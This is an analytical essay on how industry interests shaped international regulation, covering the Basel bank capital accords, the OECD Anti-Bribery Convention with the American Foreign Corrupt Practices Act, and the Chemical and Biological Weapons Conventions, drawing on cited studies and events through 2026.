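Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, imagines two banks with $100 of assets each. Bank A has $5 of capital and Bank B has $2.50. If both sets of shareholders demand a 50% return, Bank A must earn $2.50 and Bank B only $1.25, so Bank B can charge its customers less. The example exaggerates Bank B's advantage, since few shareholders expect 50% and Bank B must pay interest on the extra $2.50 it borrows. With a 15% return and 5% interest, the advantage is 25 cents per $100 lent, which is still enough to matter to a large company comparing offers from several banks.

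The 1988 accord required banks to hold capital equal to 8% of their "risk-weighted" assets, with safer types of asset counting for less. A $100 mortgage had a weight of 50%, so it counted as $50 and required $4 of capital.

| Asset worth $100 | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Government bond from a rich country | 0% | $0 |
| Loan to a bank in a rich country | 20% | $1.60 |
| Mortgage | 50% | $4 |
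| Loan to a company | 100% | $8 |

Only a quarter of the required capital had to be the strongest kind, essentially shareholders' equity. The rest could include subordinated debt, which a failing bank repays only after its other debts, and part of any unrealised gains on shares the bank owned.

### From the debt crisis to an international rule

In the early 1980s several Latin American governments could no longer service their debts. The nine largest American commercial banks had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, so a complete default would have left the banks insolvent. According to Oatley, American policymakers turned to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which would lend to the debtor governments so that those governments could keep paying the banks. The IMF needed 47% more resources for this, including $8.4 billion from the United States.

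Congress agreed to pay but wanted stricter regulation of the banks in return, so it passed the International Lending Supervision Act in 1983. Vander Schaaf's *The International Lending Supervision Act of 1983* describes the law as an attempt to force banks to lend more responsibly.

According to Oatley, American banks opposed higher capital requirements. They were already struggling to compete with foreign banks, especially Japanese ones, and argued that this was partly because capital rules differed between countries. Japan's rules were comparatively lenient, so a further American increase would widen the gap. Congress responded by linking higher requirements at home to an international agreement. The banks had complained about uneven rules rather than asked for strict ones everywhere, and they would probably have preferred no increase at all.

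Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, reports that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was worried about falling capital at a time of growing financial risk, and about the disadvantage that stricter rules could impose on American banks. In 1987 the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England agreed on a common definition of capital and system of risk weights. The agreement also covered commitments that banks kept off their balance sheets, such as guarantees.

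Simmons writes that, by some accounts, Japan, Germany and France accepted the Anglo-American scheme with minor changes because their banks might otherwise fall short of the standards in New York and London. Central bankers from the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, adopted the guidelines in December 1987 and gave banks until 1992 to comply.

### Safety or a transfer from Japan

Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* that American policymakers proposed the accord to solve a domestic political problem. Voters were angry at the banks, which resented new rules, and an international standard could shift part of the cost onto Japanese competitors. Oatley and Nabors conclude that the United States meant to redistribute income from Japanese to American banks, and that the accord offered no joint gains. Other governments agreed only after the United States had used its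 financial power to prevent them from keeping the existing arrangement.

Kapstein puts more weight on financial stability. Banking had become so international that national rules no longer controlled its risks well. Governments also wanted their banks to be competitive, and many had loosened their rules to give them a cost advantage. Kapstein argues that regulators gradually came to see the danger in the same way, and that the United States and Britain then led them to an agreement.

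Both accounts give the United States a leading role, and they disagree mainly about whether safety required an international rule. Oatley argues in the later article that it did not, because each government could have regulated its own banks. But banks lend heavily to each other. Simmons reports that claims on other banks averaged about 58% of total assets between 1983 and 1997 in countries reporting to the Bank for International Settlements. A badly capitalised Japanese bank could therefore have endangered American banks, however strictly American regulators supervised them.

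More than 100 countries eventually adopted the accord's standards, many with no obligation to do so, but this doesn't necessarily mean they found the rules useful. Simmons points out that once the main financial centres had adopted a standard, banks elsewhere risked looking inferior if they did not meet it. A country could therefore benefit from copying the rule and still wish that nobody had introduced it.

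The accord's stated aims, as quoted by the Cato Institute, were to make international banking sounder and to reduce "an existing source of competitive inequality among international banks". The history fits both. The debt crisis explains why Congress wanted more capital, while competition from Japan better explains why the requirement had to be international. Oatley and Nabors are persuasive about the second point, but a regulator who cared only about safety would also have had reason to want Japan included, because business would otherwise have moved to the banks with the lowest capital ratios.

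### What happened to the Japanese banks

Investors did not expect the accord to take income from Japanese banks, if that was its purpose. Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, compared how bank shares moved as news of the accord emerged with how they would be expected to move given the market as a whole. Shareholders in Japanese banks gained 31.63%, while those in other countries' banks saw no significant change. Wagster takes this as evidence that the accord left the Japanese banks' pricing advantage in place.

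The result has at least two possible explanations. Japanese banks owned large stakes in other companies, and Tokyo share prices were very high in the late 1980s. The banks could count part of their unrealised gains as capital, so the 8% requirement may have looked easy to meet. Investors may also have feared something worse. An event study measures surprise, so a costly rule can raise share prices if it turns out milder than expected. Lenient implementation by the Japanese government is a less likely explanation. *Market Reaction to National Discretion in Implementing the Basle Accord* (Wagster, Kolari and Cooper, 1996) examined announcements about the details that the accord left to each country, and found that overall they did not systematically favour any country's banks.

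Wagster's finding is better evidence about the accord's effects than about the motives behind it, because American officials may have wrongly expected the accord to hurt Japanese banks. The finding does weaken the claim that American banks benefited, since their shareholders gained nothing measurable.

The accord became more of a burden on Japanese banks when the country's stock market collapsed, because falling share prices wiped out much of the unrealised gains they had been counting as capital. Ito and Sasaki (2002), in *Impacts of the Basle Capital Standard on Japanese Banks' Behavior*, found that between 1990 and 1993 banks with lower capital ratios tended to issue more subordinated debt and cut their lending. Some Japanese banks later gave up on the 8% ratio and settled for the 4% that Japan required of purely domestic banks. The rule did eventually restrain American banks' main competitors,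 but only after a crash that the negotiators could hardly have planned on.

### Large banks and their own risk models

The accord's risk weights were crude, and banks soon learned to exploit them. A loan to a very safe company required the same $8 of capital per $100 as a loan to a heavily indebted start-up, which paid more interest. Banks could also bundle loans into securities and move them off their balance sheets, which reduced the capital they needed but not their risk. Oatley cites a Federal Reserve estimate that securities used this way amounted to more than a quarter of total assets at the ten largest American banks. Moving their best loans cost banks the least, so the loans they kept were worse on average.

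In 1998 the Basel Committee announced a revision of the rules, promising that it would at least maintain the overall level of capital and would promote fair competition between banks. Lall explains how the final version, Basel II, ended up doing neither.

The main lobbyist was the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington association of large banks. From November 1997 it pressed the committee to let banks estimate credit risk with their own models. It argued that the models measured risk more accurately than the fixed weights, a reasonable point given how easily banks had got around them. Regulators were sceptical. Bank of England economists saw "significant hurdles", and Federal Reserve economists found the rating systems of large American banks less advanced than people had assumed. The committee's first draft, in 1999, devoted only a few paragraphs to the idea. By mid-2000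 every committee member supported it, and the second draft, in 2001, set it out in detail.

Small banks learned of the change too late to influence it. An official at an American community banks' association told Lall that the modelling approach was by then "already set in stone". Community banks complained that they could not afford such models, and the central banks of India and China objected that the proposals favoured large banks in rich countries. The committee made only minor changes to its treatment of credit risk before publishing the final accord in 2004.

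In a 2006 study, the committee estimated that capital requirements could fall by as much as 26.7% for banks using the most advanced models, but would rise by 1.7% for banks using the standard method. An American study estimated that total bank capital in the United States could fall by up to 20%.

The gap was even wider for some securities made from bundled loans. Under the first draft, those with the top credit rating had a risk weight of 20% at every bank, or $1.60 of capital per $100. After the IIF and a securitisation lobby complained that this was too strict, the committee cut the weight to 7% for banks with advanced models, which then needed only 56 cents, while banks using the standard method still needed $1.60.

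Lall calls this regulatory capture and explains it by timing. The IIF's co-founders included a former chairman of the committee, and its managing director was a friend of the chairman who oversaw most of the work on Basel II. The institute set up a group to advise on the revision before negotiations began. National legislatures could in principle have reopened the deal, but they had little real control because the rules were so technical. Lall rejects the idea that the United States simply imposed rules that suited its own banks, because American regional banks were among the losers.

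Lobbying can also change a regulator's mind with good arguments, and some reduction in capital requirements for banks with safe loans would have been consistent with the purpose of the revision. Capture is the more likely explanation because the committee responded so little to contrary evidence. In the mid-1990s it had allowed banks to use their own models for trading losses. When Russian bonds collapsed in 1998, Bankers Trust had five days in a single quarter with losses above the level its model predicted would be exceeded on one day in a hundred, or less than once in a quarter of about 63 trading days. The committee still carried these models over into Basel II without questioning them.

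### What the 2008 crisis showed

The financial crisis began in the American mortgage market in 2007, before governments had fully implemented Basel II, so the accord cannot have been its main cause. But the crisis discredited the accord's assumptions, because the bundled loans for which Basel II required almost no capital suffered the largest losses. A former committee member admitted to Lall that regulators had gone too far in lowering requirements for trading, adding that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks".

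Lall also cites the economist Martin Hellwig on the gap between the models' results and ordinary accounting. Some large banks reported core capital of 10% of their risk-weighted assets when their equity was only 2% of their total assets. Such a bank had $2 of equity for every $100 of assets, so a loss of more than 2% would make it insolvent. It counted that $100 as $20 when calculating its capital ratio, while the original accord would have counted it as $50 even if it had all been mortgages.

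### The dispute over Basel III

After the crisis, the leaders of the G20 demanded tougher rules, and the Basel Committee published ambitious proposals in December 2009. This time the large banks opposed the rules rather than championing them. The IIF predicted that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would reduce output in the euro area, the United States and Japan by 3.1% by 2015. The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board, another international body of regulators, estimated a loss of 0.38% over five years.

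The final agreement was weaker than many economists wanted. Economists at the Bank of England thought the capital ratio should have been at least twice as high. The agreement still let banks use their internal models, and although it capped a bank's total assets, it set the cap as high as 33 times core capital. Smaller banks supported a binding surcharge on the largest institutions, but Lall argues that they were again too late to have any influence.

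The case for capture is weaker for Basel III than for Basel II, although Lall considers both failures. Basel III raised the minimum for the strongest form of capital from 2% to 7% of risk-weighted assets, including a new buffer, and tightened the definition of capital. Large banks won concessions and delays but still ended up with a tougher rule than before.

In 2017 the committee agreed on a last set of revisions, which limit how far a bank can use its own models to reduce its capital requirement. In 2026 the United States was still working out how to apply them. That March, federal regulators withdrew a controversial 2023 plan and issued three new proposals, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Koyluoglu (2026), in *Looser Basel capital rules don't mean a windfall for bank shareholders*, expects the new proposals to lower banks'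 capital burden. Wiener (2026), in *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, argues that they would raise returns on mortgage lending enough to bring banks back into a market they had neglected.

Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the US Basel III proposals had no implementation deadline. If other countries apply the rules sooner or more strictly, their banks could make the same complaint about American banks that American banks once made about Japanese ones.

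Capital requirements in the United States also depend on stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimates what large banks would lose in a severe recession. In September 2026 it decided to average the results over two years and to invite comments on its models and scenarios every year. The vote was 6–1, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). The Federal Reserve Board (2026) presented the changes as a way to make the tests more transparent and the requirements less volatile. Annual comments will also give banks a regular chance to argue for milder assumptions, though the process is public, unlike the early discussions of Basel II.

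### Motive, beneficiaries and danger

American banks were at most reluctant champions of the 1988 accord. Congress had made higher capital requirements likely, and it was better for American banks if Japanese banks had to meet them too. This resembles standard export, in which firms under a strict domestic rule try to extend it to foreign rivals, except that the domestic rule was still largely a threat. By the time of Basel II, large banks were asking to hold less capital, which they wanted for its own sake.

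There is little evidence that the original accord enriched American banks. Basel II had much clearer winners, and they were set apart by size rather than nationality, so a large American bank had more in common with a large European bank than with a community bank in its own state.

The danger probably fell at first. Capital in the banking system rose sharply in the early 1990s, and by the end of 1993 international banks in the Group of Ten exceeded the minimum, often by a wide margin. By the end of the decade capital was declining again as banks found ways around the risk weights, and Basel II would have let it fall further.

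The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, grew stricter over time, and DuPont could profit because it had substitutes to sell. Banks had nothing comparable to gain from higher capital requirements. Each reduction in the requirements saved them money, so they had good reason to keep lobbying for reductions long after the public had lost interest in the details.

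## American exporters and the treaty against bribery

American exporters in the 1980s complained about a rule that didn't bind their foreign competitors, just as American banks objected to holding more capital than their Japanese rivals. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 made it a crime for American companies and citizens to bribe foreign officials to win or keep business. Business groups spent a decade trying to weaken it. When that failed, they campaigned for a treaty that would bind their competitors too. In 1997 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, signed the Anti-Bribery Convention.

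### A ban that only Americans had to obey

Congress passed the 1977 law after the Watergate scandal, knowing that American companies might lose some business because of it. As Gutterman (2012) describes in *Easier Done Than Said*, the Justice Department enforced the ban on bribes, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, enforced new accounting rules meant to make bribes harder to hide. Companies faced fines of up to $2 million, and individuals faced up to five years in prison.

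Elsewhere, governments often helped companies pay bribes. About half the OECD's members, including France, Germany, Australia and Switzerland, let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income. At a 50% tax rate, a $2 million bribe cost the company $1 million after the deduction. Officials in these countries argued that bribery was normal business practice in much of the world. Governments were also keen to support the industries most prone to it, such as arms, energy and large construction projects.

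Suppose an American and a French company are equally likely to win a contract worth $10 million in profit, and a $2 million bribe wins it unless the other company bribes too. Only the winner pays its bribe, and the example ignores tax.

| Situation | American firm's expected profit | French firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the French firm may bribe | $0 | $8 million |
| Both bribe | $4 million | $4 million |
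| Neither bribes | $5 million | $5 million |

Under the 1977 law, the American company was in the first row, with $0. Repeal would move it to the second row, worth $4 million, and a treaty that everyone obeyed would move it to the third, worth $5 million. If a treaty has a probability p of stopping the French bribe, it is worth $5 million × p to the American company, so it beats repeal only if p is above 80%. Once repeal is impossible, the alternative is $0, so even an unreliable treaty is worth having.

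### A decade of lobbying against the law

In 1979 a White House task force estimated that the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act cost the United States $1 billion a year in lost trade, and a draft of its report proposed drastically weakening the law. Someone leaked the draft, House Democrats objected, and the task force dropped the idea. Two years later Senator John Chafee introduced a bill to loosen the accounting rules, remove the SEC from enforcement and make it harder to prosecute companies that paid bribes through agents. The National Association of Manufacturers and the Emergency Committee for American Trade, a group of 63 large firms, supported the bill. An executive of the machinery maker Ingersoll-Rand, speaking for the manufacturers, asked Congress to let the president suspend the ban on bribery altogether.

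The Senate passed Chafee's bill in November 1981, but opponents in the House held it up for years. In 1988 Congress passed a compromise as part of a larger trade law. The compromise narrowed companies' liability for payments made through agents, though they still could not deliberately ignore bribery, and it kept the SEC's role. Congress also told the president to negotiate a matching agreement at the OECD. Some lobbyists had wanted the president to be able to suspend the ban if those talks failed, but Congress left that out.

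Gutterman argues that the law survived because politicians could not defend bribery in public, whatever they thought of its commercial value. Fritz Heimann, who chaired the American branch of the anti-corruption group Transparency International, said that "you simply couldn't get representatives or senators to vote to repeal it". Opponents of the law had to present their changes as clarifications, which the law's defenders could easily attack.

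### The campaign for a treaty

An OECD working group began discussing bribery in 1989. Governments that allowed tax deductions for bribes at first firmly opposed a common ban. By 1994 at the latest, American companies strongly supported one, often through Transparency International's American branch, which presented their views to Congress. *The International Business Community and Evolving Norms regarding Foreign Bribery* credits the private sector with a key role in making foreign bribery an international issue, and attributes its efforts to a desire to compete on equal terms.

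In May 1998 the chief executives of 35 companies, including Boeing, General Electric and DuPont, urged the Senate to ratify the convention quickly. They warned that less committed governments would use any American delay to undermine the convention. Ingersoll-Rand signed the letter, 17 years after one of its executives had asked for a power to suspend the American ban. The National Association of Manufacturers and the Emergency Committee for American Trade had also changed sides.

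Abbott and Snidal (2002), in *Values and Interests*, model how people with moral aims and people with material ones interact when governments make international law. They argue that only the two kinds of aim together can explain the turning points in the convention's history. In this case the companies and the campaigners worked through the same organisation, whereas the bootleggers and Baptists in Yandle's story never need to meet.

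Gutterman gives values a narrower role. Commercial interest is enough to explain why companies switched to supporting a treaty after 1988, but not why they had failed to get the law weakened. On this account, moral pressure mattered most before the treaty campaign began, because it ruled out the weaker law that business preferred. That seems right for the American companies, but it does not explain why France and Germany eventually agreed to give up an advantage.

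The convention came into force in February 1999. Each member had to make bribing foreign officials a crime at home and let other members review its performance. The original signatories, which did not include China, accounted for 64% of world exports and 85% of foreign direct investment.

### What the American ban cost exporters

The $1 billion estimate of 1979 is weak evidence. Officials at the SEC and the Justice Department said much of the task force's draft reflected intense business lobbying. Even if the estimate was accurate, the sum was small compared with the American trade deficit, which reached $148.5 billion in 1985, although a few industries may have borne most of it. In a 1981 survey by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, 55% of large industrial firms objected to the law or said it cost them business. The survey recorded companies' opinions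 rather than their lost sales. Senator William Proxmire, who had sponsored the 1977 law, argued that it had curbed bribery without harming exports.

Later research on the convention gives the exporters some support. Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, cite studies that found it reduced signatories' exports to highly corrupt countries and their investment there. If German and French companies lost business there because of a ban on bribery, American companies probably did too under the earlier American ban, though the studies do not establish how much.

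### Evidence from Vietnam

A treaty that makes companies afraid to bribe also makes them afraid to admit it, so a fall in reported bribery may only mean that fewer companies are telling the truth. Jensen and Malesky avoided this problem in a yearly survey of foreign companies in Vietnam. They divided the companies at random into two groups and asked each company how many steps on a list it had taken to obtain a business licence. One group's list had three harmless steps, such as hiring a law firm. The other group's list added a fourth, paying an informal charge. Companies did not have to say which steps they had taken, so they could count a bribe without directly admitting to it. The second group reported 1.882 steps on average and the first 1.629. The difference of 0.253 implies that about 25% of the companies had paid a bribe.

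Jensen and Malesky then compared companies that registered in Vietnam before and after the start of 2010, when the OECD began a tougher round of reviews. Reviewers visited each country and examined how it had dealt with particular cases. Among companies that registered before 2010, 30% of those from signatory countries had paid bribes, against 21% of those from other countries. Among companies that registered later, the rate fell by eight percentage points for those from signatory countries and rose to nearly 27% for the rest. After adjusting for industry, size and other company features, Jensen and Malesky estimated that the rate for companies from signatory countries fell by 19.3 points relative to the rest.

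Most of that figure comes from a rise in bribery by companies outside the treaty. In the adjusted estimates, their rate rose by 14.4 points, so the signatories' rate fell by only about five. Jensen and Malesky treat the rise as a guide to what signatory companies would have done without the convention, since many observers thought corruption was increasing after Vietnam joined the World Trade Organization in 2007.

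But the convention may itself have caused some of the rise. In a shorter account of the study, Jensen and Malesky suggest that officials may have demanded more bribes from other companies to make up for lost income, or that the convention drove out some investors, leaving the rest with less competition. Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) call such effects "regulatory leakage". According to the Duke Center for International Development's *Did OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery*, the increase among outsiders was large enough to offset the fall among members. If leakage explains much of that increase, the 19.3 points overstate what the convention achieved.

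The survey also missed bribes that companies paid through intermediaries. It treated hiring a law firm as a harmless step, but some law firms pay the official and hide the cost in their bill. A company that switched to this method after 2010 would look as if it had stopped bribing. The survey covered bribes to win government contracts only for the previous year, so it could not compare behaviour before and after the tougher reviews. Companies from signatory countries appeared less likely to pay these bribes, but this result was not robust.

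### Uneven enforcement

Among companies whose home governments had investigated or punished at least one foreign bribe in the previous year, the bribery rate fell by about eight points, or 22.5 points relative to companies outside the treaty. The rate stayed flat among companies whose governments had done neither. Jensen and Malesky attribute these companies' restraint, while their competitors bribed more, to concern for their reputations, because a critical OECD report could embarrass them even if no prosecutor at home investigated.

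By 2013 more than half the member countries had done little or nothing to enforce the treaty, according to the OECD's secretary-general. Transparency International counted only the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland as active enforcers. OECD reviewers complained that Australian police had received 28 reports of foreign bribery but only one case had led to prosecutions. The reviews seemed to have some effect. Members opened 150 new investigations in the four years after the tougher round of reviews began, up from 80 in the four years before. But Drago Kos, who chaired the OECD's working group on bribery, acknowledged that "we cannot literally force them to do anything".

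Half the treaty's members barely enforced it, so American exporters could easily have gained more from repeal of the American ban on foreign bribery. The treaty was still better for them than being the only exporters bound by such a ban.

### The American pause of 2025

In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening cases under the 1977 law for 180 days, unless the attorney general made an exception, and to review existing ones. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (2025), says that prosecuting Americans "for routine business practices in other nations" harms competitiveness and therefore national security. Before signing it, Trump told reporters that the law "sounds good on paper but practically it's a disaster", according to IBA Global Insight's *Trump's 'America First' stamp on foreign bribery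 enforcement*. The pause did not cover the SEC, but the Justice Department had always been the main enforcer. The department's busiest year was 2019, during Trump's first term, when it brought 37 enforcement actions, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

Business lobbyists had made much the same argument about competitiveness in the 1980s, and some had asked for the president to have the power to suspend the law. Congress never granted it. Trump achieved a similar result by instructing prosecutors, so members of Congress did not have to vote to allow bribery. In his order, he also criticized excessive enforcement rather than the ban itself. Gutterman's point about what politicians can say in public therefore still partly holds, but that constraint protected the law's text better than its enforcement.

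The pause ended in June 2025, when the department issued new guidelines, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ FCPA Guidelines End the Enforcement Pause*. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum from the Deputy Attorney General* says they aim to limit "undue burdens" on American companies abroad and target conduct that directly harms American national interests. Prosecutors are to prioritize bribery that involves drug cartels, threatens national security or deprives American companies of business. The guidelines rule out choosing cases by a company's nationality, but Transparency International U.S.'s *Four Takeaways from the DOJs New Guidance* (2025) questions how this fits with their repeated focus on harm to American businesses. Prosecutors looking for bribes that hurt American companies will often find that a foreign rival paid them. The law, which once put American exporters at a disadvantage,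 could then mainly raise their rivals' costs.

Enforcement was "almost non-existent" in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Mondaq's *FCPA Year in Review 2025*. The Justice Department dropped several pending cases but continued or opened others (DLA Piper, *FCPA year in review*, 2026). It also released some companies early from settlements they had made to avoid prosecution, but pursued individuals and a few companies whose bribery it could connect to its new priorities (Anderson, *Making Sense of the Pause, Reset and Emergent Risk in FCPA Enforcement*). Nephew (2026) concludes in *A Year Later* that the pause, staff cuts and reversals on sanctions weakened American enforcement and leadership on corruption.

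Some enforcement had resumed by late 2026, but little of it was aimed at American companies. In October a former sales manager at the aircraft maintenance firm BizJet pleaded guilty to conspiring to bribe Latin American officials, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). BizJet had settled its own part of that case in 2012, so the plea is weak evidence that the Justice Department wanted to bring new cases. In November the department announced its first case under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, a newer law against foreign officials who demand bribes. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) warns that such cases may also draw attention to companies that dealt with the officials.

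Other signatories have not followed the American lead so far. Australian and Brazilian authorities resolved long-running foreign bribery investigations in October 2026. Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees signs that European governments will uphold the rules without the United States. If they do, the regime that American exporters campaigned for can outlast the US government's support for it.

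The pause is better evidence about the American government's commitment than about the exporters'. A president ordered it, long after the executives who wrote to the Senate in 1998 had left their posts. But the exporters' support had always depended on foreign competitors obeying the same rule, and many governments never enforced it. American companies had tried to loosen the rule at home before they tried to extend it abroad, so it is not very surprising that a later government loosened it.

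### The contrast with patents and copyright

American exporters also campaigned for TRIPS, the 1994 intellectual property agreement that binds members of the World Trade Organization. Drug, software and entertainment companies wanted other countries to protect their patents and copyrights. Members must, for example, grant medicines patent protection for at least 20 years from the date of application. Most of the new duties fell on countries that had offered weaker protection and on local companies that copied foreign products. The United States had to change relatively little, and the companies behind the agreement mostly gained rights.

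By contrast, executives of an exporter that backed the bribery convention could still go to prison for the company's bribes. Yet the convention added almost nothing to what American law already required. The exporters' real concession was to make that law harder to repeal, because repeal would now also break a treaty, but by 1998 they had largely given up on repeal. The convention also has weaker enforcement than TRIPS, since a government that ignores it faces a critical report rather than possible trade sanctions.

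### Motive, winners and the effect on bribery

The exporters' motive is unusually well documented because they spent a decade asking for something else before they asked for a treaty. They wanted to stop losing contracts, and getting other countries to adopt the American standard was their second choice. Transparency International's campaigners had a sincere moral aim, but the companies became enthusiastic after the 1988 compromise, not in response to any new evidence of bribery's harm.

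It is less clear who benefited. American exporters probably gained against competitors from Britain and Germany, which eventually enforced the ban, but much less against those from countries that did not. Chinese companies and others from outside the convention may have gained because it restrained their competitors. The effects differed by home country and do not appear to have entrenched large firms. The most likely losers were inefficient firms that had relied on bribes to win business.

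Bribery by companies from signatory countries probably fell modestly, mainly where governments enforced the law. Jensen and Malesky regard the convention's effect on bribery worldwide as an open question. The best evidence comes from business licences in a single country, where companies from countries outside the convention were bribing more.

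## Chemical manufacturers and the ban on chemical weapons

Unlike the bribery convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in January 1993, gave American companies new duties. They had to declare what they made and let international inspectors into their plants. Their main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), campaigned for the treaty anyway. In the 1920s, chemical companies had helped keep the United States out of a much weaker treaty that would not have regulated their plants.

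### Why a weapons treaty covers civilian plants

A country can make chemical weapons with ordinary commercial equipment, whereas nuclear weapons require a large, specialised industry. Most of the ingredients of chemical weapons also go into products such as pesticides, medicines, plastics and paint. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, gives the example of thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink that a chemist can turn into mustard agent in a single step. Destroying existing weapons would achieve little if a government could secretly have a pesticide factory make new ones.

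The convention bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons, and gave its members ten years to destroy their stocks. To deter secret production, it sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how close they are to being weapons and how widely industry uses them. A fourth group covers other organic chemicals.

| Group | Commercial use | Yearly output that a plant must report | Yearly output that allows routine inspection | Notice of a visit |
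|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and their final ingredients | Little or none | 100 g | 10 kg | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2: possible weapons and other key ingredients | Low to moderate | 1 kg to 1 tonne | 10 kg to 10 tonnes | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3: older weapons and other ingredients | High | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | High | 30 or 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |

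The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an agency in The Hague, carries out the inspections. In the early 1990s, the United States had about 20,000 chemical plants and a third of the world's production capacity, so its companies had a lot at stake in how the inspections worked.

### From opposing a ban to supporting one

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let countries keep making and storing them. Some American companies had produced poison gas during the First World War. *U.S. Ratification Failure* describes how they lobbied against the protocol alongside the head of the Army's Chemical Warfare Service, veterans' groups and the American Chemical Society. A Senate committee approved the protocol, but the full Senate never voted on it. NTI, a non-profit concerned with weapons of mass destruction, attributes this to lobbying by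 the Chemical Warfare Service and the industry. The United States did not ratify it until 1975.

The industry was still seeking military work in the 1960s. HuffPost UK's *What Happened to the US Army's Chemical Weapons?* describes research by Karen Winzoski on an association of officers and executives, funded by chemical companies, that lobbied alongside the Army's Chemical Corps. Between 1959 and 1964, Pentagon spending on chemical and biological warfare research rose from $35 million to $158 million a year.

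Public anger over the use of napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in the Vietnam War convinced manufacturers that military production could seriously damage their image, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Seven companies later paid about $180 million to settle claims over Agent Orange, and Monsanto's share was nearly half. In 1978 the CMA began to support a global ban on chemical weapons. In 1990 Occidental's chemical subsidiary refused to sell the Army an ingredient for a new nerve gas weapon. That refusal is better evidence of a change of attitude than any public statement, because the company gave up a sale, though probably a small one.

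### How the industry shaped the inspections

In 1987 the board of the Chemical Manufacturers Association committed the association to work for the treaty and set up a group of senior executives from ten companies, led by Will Carpenter of Monsanto, to meet regularly with American officials. Two years later, companies representing about 95% of the world's chemical production sent delegates to a conference with diplomats in Canberra. There, trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and western Europe pledged to support a ban, and their experts later advised the negotiators in Geneva.

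Much of this advice concerned trade secrets. An inspector who saw how a company arranged its equipment, or at what temperature it ran a reaction, might tell a competitor. The CMA helped write the inspection procedures and tested them at working plants. Under the final treaty, a government can negotiate an agreement for a particular plant that sets out what inspectors may see, and the company can cover sensitive equipment before they arrive. Routine inspections of plants in the two least dangerous groups last no more than 24 hours.

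As well as asking for limits, the CMA and its foreign counterparts urged negotiators in June 1991 to extend random inspections to any plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. The draft treaty concentrated on plants that already made dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. Wider coverage would make it harder for a government to hide weapons production in an ordinary factory, and would subject more of the Western companies' competitors to inspection. The American government first favoured the idea, then narrowed it to keep inspectors away from sensitive military sites. Some developing countries also wanted narrower coverage. The final treaty covered many more plants than the draft, but fewer than the companies had proposed.

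### The Senate vote and the threat to exports

The treaty still needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed it. The CMA's president, Frederick Webber, defended it at a hearing recorded in the committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). He brought a letter of support from the association's board, signed by executives of DuPont, Dow and Monsanto, among others. Remillard's *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) quotes a leader of the association as saying that each senator "acts surprised" to find the chemical industry behind the treaty.

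By then the companies had a new reason to want ratification. The treaty requires its members to restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined, and about 70 countries had already ratified it, enough to bring it into force without the United States. Webber warned that the industry could lose "hundreds of millions in overseas sales", according to *Business backs the CWC*, a collection of statements published by the Federation of American Scientists. Clinton (1997) used a similar figure in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*. The industry exported about $60 billion a year, so even a loss of $900 million would have been only 1.5% of its exports.

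The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than required. One of Krepon, Smithson and Parachini's essays on the campaign is subtitled "How Washington Barely Ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention".

### Why drug companies resisted similar inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no system of inspections. In 1995, governments began negotiating a protocol to add one. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001 (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

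During the talks, the American drug, biotechnology and animal-medicine associations wrote to senior officials to oppose a proposal for "clarification visits" to their plants, according to Seachrist in the trade publication BioWorld. It is less clear how much their opposition mattered. BioCentury's *Bush revisits biowarfare treaty* (2001) attributed the American withdrawal to the industry's fear of espionage. Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, denied that drug-industry lobbying had decided the matter, though he listed the risk to confidential business information among his reasons (USINFO, 2001). Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks would have failed even without the American withdrawal, because some governments had wanted to weaken the convention all along.

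Drug and biotechnology associations had endorsed the chemical treaty, according to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, so their members were not hostile to arms control in general. But that treaty was less demanding for them because it exempted plants that make organic chemicals by biological processes, whereas the biological protocol would have opened their own sites to inspectors.

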